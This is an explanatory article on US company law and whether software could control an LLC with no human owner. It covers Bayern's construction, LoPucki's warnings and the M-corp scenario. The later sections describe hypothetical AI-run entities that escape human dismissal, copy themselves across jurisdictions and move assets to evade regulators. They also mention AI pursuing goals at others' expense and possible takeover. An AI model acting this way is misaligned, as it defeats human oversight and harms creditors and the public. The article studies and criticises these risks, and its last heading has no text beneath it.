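# Legal entities controlled by AI without human members

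## How companies act, and who normally controls them

A legal entity is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are the most familiar kind. So far, humans have made the decisions for such entities, as owners, directors or hired staff. For about a decade, some legal scholars have argued that company law, especially US law on limited liability companies (LLCs), already lets software take over that role completely, so that an entity could hold a bank account or a building with no human owning or running it. Whether they are right depends on some ordinary rules about how companies are formed, act and end.

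### The company is a person and its software is not

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Ohio, sells printed hiking maps and wants to do it through a company. She sends Delaware's Secretary of State a certificate of formation and pays $70. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the certificate must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, but it need not name an owner. Once the certificate is filed, Fenwick Maps LLC is "a separate legal entity" until the certificate is cancelled. The maps in the storeroom now belong to the company, not to Ruth. The company may carry on any lawful business except banking, and the Delaware Code expressly allows it to guarantee other people's debts and trade derivatives.

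Legal personhood in this sense is close to a bookkeeping device. It puts property, debts and lawsuits under one name. Fenwick Maps cannot think or feel, and nobody had to show that it could for it to become a legal person.

Whether an AI system is itself a legal person is a separate question. The Delaware Code's definition of "person" covers humans, partnerships, companies, trusts, estates, associations, governments and "any other individual or entity". It does not list computer programs, and a lawyer who wanted to include one under the closing words would have to show that a program already counts as an entity, which is the point in doubt. So a program cannot own Fenwick's maps, and a customer cannot sue it. But it might determine what Fenwick Maps does, and Fenwick Maps already has the rights to own and to sue. The debate focuses on company law because an AI in control of a legal entity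 would need no legal status of its own.

### Who decides and who signs

The owners of an LLC are its members, like the shareholders of a corporation. Unless they agree otherwise, the members also run it, and under the Delaware Code their votes count in proportion to their shares of the profits. Ruth is the only member, so she decides everything. She can also appoint a manager, who may be a member, an outsider or another company, and delegate as much of the management as she likes. Suppose she appoints Tomas.

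Running a company is separate from committing it to a contract. A company can't sign a contract itself, so someone has to act for it, and the law of agency determines when that person's act counts as the company's own. In law, an agent is a person with the power to act for another. (The "AI agents" of the technology press are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the name gives them no legal standing.) In Delaware, every member and every manager can bind an LLC unless its internal rules provide otherwise. If either Ruth or Tomas orders $8,000 worth of paper for Fenwick Maps, the company owes the mill $8,000.

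Other states have a different default rule. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a model statute that states can adopt, a member is not the company's agent merely because she is a member. Iowa has enacted the same rule in the Iowa Code's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2026). In an Iowa company, Ruth's signature would bind the business if the company had authorised her to sign, or if it had led the mill to reasonably believe that it had. Lawyers call the second case apparent authority, and even junior employees can have it. A storeroom clerk who has placed the paper order every month with Tomas's knowledge can probably commit the company to one more order, even if Tomas has privately forbidden it.

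A Delaware member or manager may also delegate any or all of their management powers to other persons, and the delegation is normally irrevocable if its terms make it so. The delegator remains a member or manager, so the person with the title and the person who decides can lawfully be different people.

If Ruth had formed a corporation, there would be one more layer. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board directs the business, and officers such as a president or a treasurer sign documents day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each director must be a natural person, meaning a human being, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A corporation's founding certificate can assign the board's powers to other persons, but the standard arrangement puts humans in charge. The LLC statute requires only that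 a manager be a "person", which can be another LLC. This difference is much of the reason the argument about software focuses on LLCs.

### Debts, private rules and the end of a company

Under limited liability, if the mill delivers the paper and Fenwick Maps cannot pay, the mill can ordinarily claim only what the company owns. The Delaware Code makes the debts of an LLC its own, and no member or manager owes them merely because of that position. The protection does not cover a person's own wrongs, so if Tomas injures a customer while delivering maps, the customer can sue Tomas as well as the company. Ruth can also waive the protection by guaranteeing the debt, and a cautious mill might ask her to. Courts sometimes set it aside when an owner has used a company as a mere extension of herself. All of these remedies require a human being to claim against, and if an entity has no owner, its creditors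 cannot pursue one when its account is empty.

The operating agreement is the private contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, including how it makes decisions. Delaware's statute calls it the limited liability company agreement and allows it to be written, oral or implied. Ruth can make one alone, odd as an agreement with oneself may seem. The Uniform Law Commission explains that early LLC statutes required at least two members, and that the agreement remained central to the statutes when states began to allow single-member LLCs.

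How much such an agreement can do depends on the statute that governs it. Delaware's stated policy, in the Delaware Code, is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. Under Delaware law, Ruth's agreement could release Tomas from his fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for the company, but not from the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. It could also deny votes to some members or require an outsider's consent for any amendment. The uniform act is stricter. An agreement may reduce the duties of loyalty and care only within limits that a court can review, and it may not excuse bad faith or knowing violations of law.

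Dissolution is the first step in ending a company. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves on a date or event that its agreement specifies or, unless the agreement provides otherwise, when members with more than two thirds of the profits vote for it. A court can also order dissolution, at the request of a member or manager, when it is no longer "reasonably practicable" to carry on the business as the agreement requires. An LLC that loses its last member also dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets. The D.C. Code's *Events causing dissolution* has a similar rule, with a limit of 90 consecutive days. Much of the dispute about the memberless LLC, one whose last member has left but which has not dissolved, concerns provisions like these.

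After a company dissolves, someone, often the manager, has to wind it up by selling what it owns, paying its creditors and passing anything left over to the members. The company remains a legal person until its certificate is cancelled.

### The names on file, and the law that applies

Every Delaware LLC must have a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that receives lawsuits and official letters and forwards them. Ruth pays a firm to do this. The company must give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive its messages. Each Delaware LLC should therefore have at least one human who can be reached, but that person may be an employee or someone else the company designates, and need not own or manage it. If the company names nobody, the agent may resign, and if the company then fails to find a replacement, it loses its certificate.

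The public register is limited evidence of who controls a company. Under the uniform act, the filing office's task is "ministerial", meaning that it must file any document that contains the required information and comes with the fee. Filing creates no presumption that the contents are true. Delaware requires an LLC to keep a list of its members and managers, but only in its own records. If Ruth transfers her membership in Fenwick to Larch Holdings LLC, another company she owns, Fenwick's list of members will show only Larch Holdings. Ruth is still the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls an entity, whatever names are on the register. Investigators look for the beneficial owner because there may be several layers of companies between an entity and that person.

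Delaware law governs the internal affairs of Ruth's company, even if she has never been to Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of formation governs a company's internal organisation, including who its managers are, what they owe the owners and how the owners vote. If Ruth and Tomas sued each other in Ohio, the court would normally apply Delaware law to decide whether she had validly dismissed him. American courts have applied the doctrine since the 1860s, and according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, every state now follows some version of it. The doctrine also applies across national borders. In *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Panamanian law governed the internal affairs of a company formed in Panama. About two million entities have Delaware as their legal home, so its rules on internal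 organisation affect companies operating far outside the state.

The doctrine has limits. Delaware's company law leaves subjects such as competition and labour to the law of the places where a company does business, according to the State of Delaware's *About Delaware’s General Corporation Law*. The doctrine also doesn't settle whether somebody had the power to bind a company to an outsider. The Uniform Law Commission points instead to the law of the state where that person and the outsider dealt with each other. Courts have also narrowed the doctrine over time, and *Dormancy and Delaware* describes it as a presumption about which law to apply, which the US Supreme Court has declined to make a constitutional rule. Other states still have some room to object to what Delaware allows.

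### Three situations that news reports confuse

Reports of companies "run by AI" can refer to any of three arrangements, and the law sees them very differently.

In the most common arrangement, AI is a tool of a company that humans own and manage. Fenwick Maps might use a program that forecasts demand and orders paper without asking anyone. The program is equipment even if Tomas rarely looks at it. Its orders commit the company because Tomas set it to place them on the company's behalf, and he can lower its spending limit or switch it off at any time. The same applies to a founder who says an AI runs her business, as long as she or another human holds the manager's powers.

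AI can also manage a company that a human owns. Ruth dismisses Tomas and leaves the manager's decisions to the program, but she remains the member. Delaware's present statute requires a manager to be a person, so the program could not hold that office. In law, Ruth would be running the company herself and choosing to follow the program's output. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by John Nay, head of the firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, describes the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC would formally put an AI agent in charge of daily business, with a single member responsible for keeping the company adequately funded. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* presented this as an entity "with no human in charge", which is a fair description of the daily running but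 leaves out the member. The member may itself be a company, so one might have to go up several levels to find the human.

The scholarly argument centres on AI control of an entity that has no human owner. For example, Ruth's operating agreement could direct Fenwick Maps to act as the program determines, and Ruth could then leave without anyone taking her place. If the company survives her departure, no one has the right to replace the program, rewrite the agreement, collect the profits or vote to dissolve. Fenwick Maps is then an algorithm-controlled entity, meaning that software makes its decisions and no human has the legal power to overrule them. Physical access does not give anyone that legal power. A technician with the server password could stop the program, but the password would not give him the right to spend Fenwick's money.

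Ownership doesn't always show which arrangement a company has, so it is more useful to ask who could lawfully make the company stop. The Delaware Code lets an operating agreement deny a member any vote and restrict amendments to the agreement. Ruth could therefore, in principle, still own Fenwick Maps and be unable to overrule the program.

Some scholars argue that existing LLC law already permits software to control an entity with no human owner or manager. Others consider this a serious danger because such an entity could hold money and do harm with no human for a court to punish. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect any ban to fail and propose instead to give AI-run businesses a recognised legal form and an owner who is required to keep them funded.

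## The argument that software can already control a company

The argument comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University whose first degree was in computer science. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin lets anyone with the right cryptographic key send and receive payments without a bank, and that a program can use a key as easily as a person can. A program that stored backup copies of customers' files could charge for the service and pay for its own disk space, with no account in any human's name. Software could therefore control money in practice, but it still had no legal way to own a building or go to court. Bayern proposed using an LLC to make both possible.

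In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined a corporation that becomes ownerless by buying back all its shares. Bayern added steps that he believes a founder can take today under existing LLC statutes.

### The construction

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A person, the founder, files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
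2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a software system determines, on whatever terms and conditions the founder writes in.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the system runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The transfer matters because whoever owned the server or the code could otherwise take them back. The withdrawal matters more because, as *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) points out, members can normally amend an operating agreement. A founder who stayed could therefore replace the software at any time and keep the profits.

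Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own a server. The agreement to follow software is less certain, because work by the law professor Lauren Scholz suggests that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer contracts and that the founder can make the terms as precise as she needs to. The main dispute is over the founder's exit. Bayern reads the usual 90-day limit on memberless companies as a default that the operating agreement can change, while Matthew Scherer, who has published several critiques of the arrangement, thinks courts would not let the company continue.

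Bayern offers two fallbacks in case a court requires an LLC to have members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human member. Corporation statutes usually stop shares held in a circle like this from voting, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule.

The other fallback keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines a thousand strangers who each accept a small fee to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 votes for any new business decision or amendment. Twenty of them are paid more to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. He adds that such extremes are rarely necessary, since four people who like the project could require unanimity among themselves and promise by private contract not to interfere. This version is weaker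 than he suggests, because the four would still have the legal power to overrule the software if they all agreed to release one another from their promises.

### How an agreement can adopt what a machine does

Suppose a couple hire a marquee for their wedding under a contract that cancels the booking, with a full refund, if the gauge on the village hall records wind above 40 miles an hour. On the morning of the wedding the gauge reads 46. The booking is cancelled and the hire firm owes the couple a refund, although no person decided anything that morning. The contract gave the reading this legal effect without the gauge having to agree to anything.

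Bayern's central idea is that an operating agreement can do the same for everything a company does. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern described agreements as "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that the two share a structure. Both consist of instructions about what is to happen under which conditions, and an agreement can name any output of a program as one of its conditions. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls this idea of Bayern's the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. Under the principle, the private rules of a legal entity can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the entity's own acts. The paper also covers how much room German, Swiss and UK company law leaves for this.

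The system only needs to be one whose state a court can establish. Economists who study contracts call such a state verifiable. The system does not need to be intelligent. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, remarks that a dog could control a legal entity if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. For instance, a founder might write an agreement under which the company gives $100 to an animal shelter each time the dog steps on a pedal.

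Much of this already happens piecemeal. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021), Bayern mentions a colleague who was due a pay rise that a bulk computer process would put into effect. Possibly no human knew the new figure, but the employer still owed it. His book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) gives the example of a program that reads an electricity meter over a mobile network and produces a binding bill. He also points to trusts that direct how money should be spent after a donor's death, which he regards as algorithms that the donor hopes humans will carry out.

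Controlling a whole company goes much further than controlling a pay rise, but Bayern thinks the change in company law makes it possible. A classical corporation needed its board to act, whereas modern LLC statutes let an operating agreement direct the company by itself. As a result, he says, something very like a contract can own property, enter into other contracts and cause lawsuits to be filed.

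### Why Bayern does not treat software as an agent

American agency law does not treat the program as the company's agent, as a manager or a storeroom clerk can be, though that might seem a simpler way to describe its role. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of that law which Bayern quotes, treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so someone whose program goes wrong is in the same legal position as someone whose drill does.

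Bayern does not think changing this rule would help much. In his chapter *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020), he argues that most of agency law translates very poorly to algorithms, because they lack intent, reasonable understanding and legal personality. A court in an agency case may have to ask what an agent reasonably believed her principal wanted, or whether she put her own interests first. Those questions make little sense for a program that calculates restocking dates. If the program's output is instead a condition in an agreement, the judge can use documents and logs to establish what the output was and what consequence the agreement attached to it.

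A second advantage for Bayern's purposes is that an agreement can operate without a principal. An agent needs a principal to act for, so describing software as an agent implies that there is a person behind it.

### A vending-machine company takes a lease

Bayern's illustration from 2014 is a network of vending machines run by software. People have to install the machines and keep them full, but the software can buy this labour just as it buys disk space. It can offer payment for the job, check that someone has done it and send the money. A lease, which Bayern's example does not include, shows how the parts work together.

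Suppose Marta owns twelve vending machines and the program that manages them. She forms Kestrel Vending LLC in a state whose statute allows a memberless company, assuming Bayern is right that such a state exists. Under its operating agreement, Kestrel accepts a lease of floor space whenever the program issues an acceptance signed with a particular cryptographic key, as long as the rent is at most $300 a month and the term at most two years. Marta transfers the machines, the server, the code and $40,000 to Kestrel, then withdraws as its only member.

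Some months later, a hospital advertises a corner of its lobby for $250 a month on a one-year lease. The program compares the price with sales at similar sites and issues a signed acceptance. The lease names Kestrel Vending LLC as the tenant, and neither Marta nor the program is a party to it. According to Bayern, Kestrel has agreed to the lease because its operating agreement made the program's acceptance Kestrel's decision. If anyone later doubts that the acceptance is genuine, a court can check the signature against the key. The hospital's property manager doesn't need to know any of this, because LLC law does not require a company to show its operating agreement to the people it deals with.

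The case is harder if the program mistakenly accepts a lease at $400. That output falls outside Marta's conditions, so the agreement does not make it Kestrel's act. But the hospital never saw the limit. If Kestrel had already paid rent on three other leases that the program accepted, the hospital would argue that it had good reason to rely on a fourth. This is the old problem of apparent authority, and a court would have to resolve it even though there is no agent in the ordinary sense. Bayern's theory works best for outputs that the agreement covers. Agency law, which he set aside as a poor fit, may still apply to the others.

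Suppose a machine leaks and ruins the lobby floor. The hospital sues Kestrel, and the papers go to Kestrel's registered agent. If nobody responds, the hospital can win by default and collect from whatever Kestrel owns. In 2014 Bayern thought that software was probably not yet good enough to know what to do about a lawsuit, though it might hire a lawyer in response to one. AI agents have since become much better at such tasks. Bayern's 2019 essay suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with the power only to respond to lawsuits, so that the software doesn't have to handle them.

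Marta owes no rent under the lease. She may still have to pay for the floor if she carelessly set a dangerous system running, because an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. Bayern acknowledges this and adds that a selfish developer may therefore have little reason to use an LLC. He suggested that future statutes might encourage developers to use LLCs by treating harm done by the software as the company's wrong alone. Anyone whose loss exceeded the company's assets would then be unable to recover the rest from the developer.

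### What Bayern claims, and what he leaves open

Bayern accepts that a robot can't legally hold the title to a house, but he claims that it can "inhabit" an LLC that holds the title, with much the same practical result. In his view, this gives the software a close substitute for legal personhood in a "thin" sense, which covers only basic private dealings such as contracts and lawsuits. He leaves aside free speech and other constitutional rights. Bayern observes that the law already gives different capacities to different legal persons, since nobody thinks that corporations can marry or that two humans can merge.

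A company set up this way is still subject to the law. In the 2019 essay, Bayern stresses that the state can regulate it and that it can be a defendant or be dissolved like any other LLC. But it lacks internal oversight, since no owner or manager has the power to change its course.

He also doubts that courts would get a good opportunity to object. He imagines a robot's LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money too if a court undid the sale. The example is a good reason for courts to leave completed deals alone, but a weaker reason to let the company carry on, because a court could uphold the purchase and still order the company to wind up, sell the house and pay its debts.

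Bayern has become more confident over time about whether such entities are desirable. In 2014 he thought it too early for definite opinions. In 2019 he set the question aside, although he quoted a warning by the law professor Lynn LoPucki that human survival may depend on rejecting his premises. By 2021, in *Autonomous Organizations*, he considered the results likely to be useful and unlikely to be dangerous, and joked that a malicious AI would hardly take over the world by buying houses. The joke understates his own argument, because he holds that an LLC controlled by software can also hire people, hold large sums of money and go to court, and those powers would worry critics more than buying houses.

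One benefit he sees is that a vending network with no owner might charge less, because it has no need to make a profit. Bayern and colleagues imagine the founder of a digital archive who wants it to last indefinitely and does not trust future managers with it. A philanthropist might want software to award grants by fixed criteria because she fears corrupt or incompetent staff more than she fears hackers, and a publisher might promise its authors that an independent program will decide who may reuse their work. In each case the founder can make a legally binding commitment not to interfere later, which is hard to do with an ordinary company.

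Bayern also argues that the legal system would benefit, because courts and legislatures would not have to decide how intelligent a program must be before its outputs have legal effect, a question he regards as intractable. He also thinks autonomous software is easier to deal with when it uses an LLC than when it has no legal form. In the 2014 essay he suggested that the state recognise memberless companies in exchange for their paying an annual fee, providing a digital address for lawsuits and satisfying judgments against them.

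### Is the founder still in control?

A sceptic might say that software controls nothing here. Marta chose the program, wrote the agreement and set the limit on rent, and she agreed in advance to everything Kestrel does. The rule that programs are tools of the people who use them supports this view.

Bayern accepts much of this, since his principle depends on a human-made agreement to give the outputs their force. His answer, pieced together from several works, is that the origin of the software's power does not determine who can take it back. He describes the whole point as setting an algorithm in motion with an enforceable commitment that its creator may not change or continue to influence it. Once Marta has withdrawn, her wishes have no more legal weight at Kestrel than a stranger's. Bayern also suggests that conventional companies may be "a quaint form of artificial intelligence", and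 says there is no fundamental difference between a business that follows procedures involving many humans and one that follows software started by humans.

I think this is right about legal power, but how "autonomous" it makes the software depends on the software. Kestrel's program applies a few rules about rent and sales, which can fairly be called Marta's rules. If she had instead told the company to follow a general-purpose AI system whose choices she could not predict, her consent would resemble that of a shareholder who votes for a director, and who agrees to the appointment but does not make each of the director's decisions.

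The problem with the simple program is instead that no one has the right to rewrite its rules when circumstances change. If card payments replace coins or the hospital trade disappears, Marta's rules may keep producing leases that no sensible owner would sign. Lawyers use the term "dead-hand control" for rule by the instructions of someone who has gone, and property law has long tried to limit it. Bayern concedes that it may be a problem for companies too, as may the growing mismatch between an agreement and the circumstances it governs. He wants company statutes to deal with dead-hand control directly, and expects the difficulties to be manageable.

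## The argument that such entities are a danger

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then at UCLA, agrees with Bayern that software can already control a legal entity, and thinks this is a reason for alarm. He argues that such entities would do best in crime and terrorism, and that company law has developed in a way that makes them very hard to stop. He doubts Bayern's claim that New York law and the uniform act let an LLC carry on with no members. But he accepts Bayern's fallback, in which two LLCs are each other's only member, and this is enough for his argument.

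Under his definition, the software must make the entity's decisions without human participation, and the software's creator must no longer be able to modify it.

### What a company adds to a program that already runs

LoPucki accepts that a program could shut down computers or publish stolen secrets without having a company. His example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. It can commit the crime and collect the money, but it can't do much with the money. To lease a building, open a bank account, order goods from Amazon or sue a supplier, it needs an identity that other people will accept.

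A company would give an AI program a real identity without breaking any law. A fake human identity is fraud, someone may always discover it, and business partners will expect to meet the person sooner or later. People are used to dealing with companies and don't find it odd when a different employee turns up each time. The company could hire those employees to open accounts, attend meetings and appear in court. Criminals already launder money through shell companies, and LoPucki expects software to do the same. The argument assumes that nobody insists on knowing who is behind the company, though a bank is more likely to insist than a supplier.

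LoPucki's argument also includes the constitutional rights that Bayern left aside. US courts have given companies some of these, including protection from unreasonable searches and the freedom to spend money on political campaigns. An entity controlled by software would have those rights too.

### Why criminals would gain most

A lawful business gains little from having no human in charge, since a human-owned competitor can use the same software and overrule it when it makes a mistake. But a criminal business with no human in charge has no leader for the police to arrest, which is why LoPucki expects these entities to have their greatest comparative advantage in crime. He finds it easy to imagine an assassination brokerage, in which a program matches killers with customers while an anonymous LLC hides where the program runs.

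LoPucki argues that removing the human makes an entity more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. This is a reply to Bayern, who had argued that these entities add little risk because a program can already do almost everything with the help of one willing person or company.

Software without sympathy would be more ruthless because it would lack the limits that almost any human controller has. LoPucki makes an exception for software programmed to care, and that exception has become more important since 2018 because developers now train AI models to refuse many harmful requests. Much of the danger therefore depends on which model a founder chooses and whether she has removed its safeguards.

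LoPucki observes that the state can threaten human controllers with prison and that their friends and relatives can pressure them, but neither works on software. He calls these entities "impossible to punish", but argues only that nobody can deter them from their goals, as distinct from particular means of reaching them. If the software's goal is profit, a large enough fine could still deter fraud by making it unprofitable. Threats would fail against software whose goal is itself the crime, such as a program built to finance terrorism.

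Others think software could have something to lose. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) gives the abstract of an article in which the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that an AI agent with a reputation record may, under certain conditions, behave well to avoid losing it. That might work for an entity that needs repeat customers who check its record, but it would do less to restrain one that can replace a bad name with a new one.

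Copying is the strongest of LoPucki's three points because it depends least on the software's goals. When he wrote, Delaware would form a company within an hour for a $1,000 fee, and copying the program takes very little time. An entity could therefore copy itself into a new company in another country and dissolve the original. If copies existed in three countries, a court could close one without affecting the others. A human-controlled business can also open three companies, but it must either find people it trusts to run them or put the same person in charge of all three, which gives a court a reason to treat them as one.

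LoPucki illustrates the value of copies with ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban these entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one would survive on average, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Countries often adopt one another's laws, so the true chance could be lower. But a single permissive country might be enough, because a company formed there can do business in most others.

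LoPucki suggests several reasons why someone might pay to start an entity that she will neither own nor control. Some founders would want to finance terrorism, harass an opponent, or have the entity send them its spare cash. Others, like Bayern's philanthropist, would trust software more than a charity's staff. Some would do it out of curiosity, which has also led people to write computer viruses.

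The last motive on his list is avoiding liability. A founder could tell the software to maximise financial return, transfer it to an entity and give up control. If it later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended that crime, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of launching it recklessly.

### Four features of company law

According to LoPucki, four features of company law leave people exposed:

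1. Software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, and not only of American LLCs.
2. An entity can quickly change the law that governs it by moving its registration, while its operations stay where they are.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the entities they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
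4. Governments compete for company registrations, and because entities can move so easily, it is almost impossible for any one government to regulate control by software.

To test the claim about other kinds of entity, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation called BA 230 Corporation. Its certificate provides that BA 230 LLC manages it in place of a board of directors. The state accepted the filing, but this is only modest evidence for the claim, since a court could still reject the arrangement.

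His claim about other countries needs more qualification. He examined eight foreign jurisdictions and found that all require a company to have owners from the start, although the owners can be other companies. Five also require a human representative. In those five, software could have "exclusive control" only if the people hired as representatives followed its instructions, and the police could still question them.

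The third feature has changed since LoPucki wrote, though the change has been partly reversed. He thought a bill that would have required American companies to identify the people who control them was unlikely to pass. Congress later enacted an ownership-reporting law, but the Trump administration rolled back its requirements. Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting* says that nearly two dozen states have sued, arguing that the rollback amounts to an illegal repeal of the law.

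### Thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a similar argument about present-day AI. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of their paper argues that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and do not deserve the rights of human beings. Their argument about machine corporations, or M-corps, concerns what happens when software gets a company's rights by running one, and it does not depend on those claims.

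Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes the main scenario. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that already recognises DAOs (organisations governed by rules in blockchain software), and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator takes action against one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one actor pretends to be many users, although here each company is real and has the right to sue.

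Companies can already take every step in the scenario. Only the number of companies and their speed would be new. A regulator with a few dozen lawyers can follow money through five companies, but perhaps not through five thousand that form replacements faster than a judge can hear a motion.

A state's power to dissolve a company matters less under the scenario. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control, because this power already serves as an off-switch. The argument is sound for one company and the government that created it. However, a court in Ohio cannot dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands, and dissolving one company does not affect its sister companies.

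Courts can often respond by reversing transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, and they sometimes disregard the separateness of companies that one person runs as a single business. LoPucki relies on that second power when he says that a human cannot safely control many copies. It seems that power should also apply to many companies that run the same program for a common purpose. A regulator would still have to prove the connection between the companies and find assets within the court's reach, so the scenario is most worrying where ownership is secret and the assets are digital.

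*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, however, that DAOs still require human input and registration in the places that recognise them. For now, somebody would have to sign those thousands of filings in the Marshall Islands.

Hoel and Aguirre also expect problems with evidence. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. Evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in the logs of its software's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Markovic adds that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. This seems a bigger problem than the size of the logs, which prosecutors can search with software. Readable logs would give prosecutors a record of reasoning that a human fraudster rarely writes down, but they would lose that advantage if nobody could read the logs.

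The term M-corp is broader than LoPucki's definition. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) treats Delaware's proposal as a shortcut to rights for AI, on the grounds that an AI that runs a company "inherits" the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. But a human chief executive does not inherit her company's rights, and she can no longer use them once the owners dismiss her. The Delaware company would have an owner, who may likewise be able to dismiss the AI. Hoel's description fits an entity whose software nobody can dismiss.

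### Which premises are about law and which are about AI

The danger argument combines claims about law with claims about what AI can do, and a reader can accept one set without the other.

The argument includes three legal claims: software can control an entity that no human may overrule; the entity can keep suing, moving property and forming companies while the authorities pursue it; and the authorities may be unable to find out what controls it. The second is the easiest to defend, since ordinary companies have these powers. The most disputed question is whether the law allows such an entity at all. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on what AI personhood would mean for safety and human dignity, takes the loophole from Bayern and LoPucki and leaves the legal details aside, which is easy to do when arguing about safety.

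The argument includes three claims about AI: that software can earn enough to cover its own costs, that it can manage lawsuits and assets across many companies at once, and that it will pursue its goals at other people's expense. In 2018, LoPucki supported the first claim by pointing out that programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but those wins showed little about running a business. The first claim is much easier to believe today because AI agents can write contracts and software.

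Someone who doubts that AI is very capable can still accept the legal claims and be worried. LoPucki thinks a simple algorithm on a computer costing a few hundred dollars could run a vending business for years. If its machines injured people after the founder had left, the victims might find no owner and no money in the business's account. Simple software would also be enough for a founder who wanted to avoid blame.

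Someone who thinks the legal argument fails can still worry about capable AI working through companies that people own. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes a danger of this kind that doesn't depend on malice. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he points out that owners could split a business among many AI entities with very little money in each, because new ones cost almost nothing. If the entities all run on the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once, and none could pay for it.

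The Marshall Islands scenario depends on both sets of claims, so it is less likely than either alone. LoPucki's gravest conclusion, that company law may "vastly multiply" the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, also assumes that some AI would try to take control from humanity and that owning companies would help it a great deal. He says that software can do massive damage without a company, so a ban on algorithm-controlled entities would reduce only the part of the danger that depends on access to the lawful economy.

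### Ordinary corporations may already behave this way

Some people would say that ordinary corporations have long posed this danger. Kuipers (2012) argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* that corporations are already artificial agents living among us, and that making them behave responsibly is a more pressing problem than a robot takeover. The writer Cory Doctorow is harsher, describing corporate personhood on his blog, Pluralistic (2026), as a way for the ruling class to manufacture "people" who serve it as a botnet, a network of machines under one hidden controller. LoPucki's own evidence gives this view some support. He cites an anonymous LLC that built a $100 million house in Los Angeles in blatant violation of building rules, presumably with a human in charge throughout.

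According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human-run competitor must also consider that someone may go to prison. People also cannot copy themselves. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery", and would require every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it.

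The strength of this answer depends on the kind of company. In a large corporation whose managers rarely face charges, the threat of prison may change few decisions, so replacing the managers with software might make less difference than Hoel and Aguirre suppose. In a small firm that launders money, the owner's fear of arrest may be the main limit on the business. That fits LoPucki's prediction that algorithm-controlled entities would prosper first in crime.

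The objection is also a weak defence of such entities. If shell companies with human owners already defeat regulators, that is a reason to tighten the rules for all companies, not to allow a kind that is harder to punish. A commenter on Hoel's essay took this view, complaining that the law had already gone too far in treating corporations and states as persons, and that they could now add AI to their arsenal.

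## The case for a company form run by AI and owned by a person

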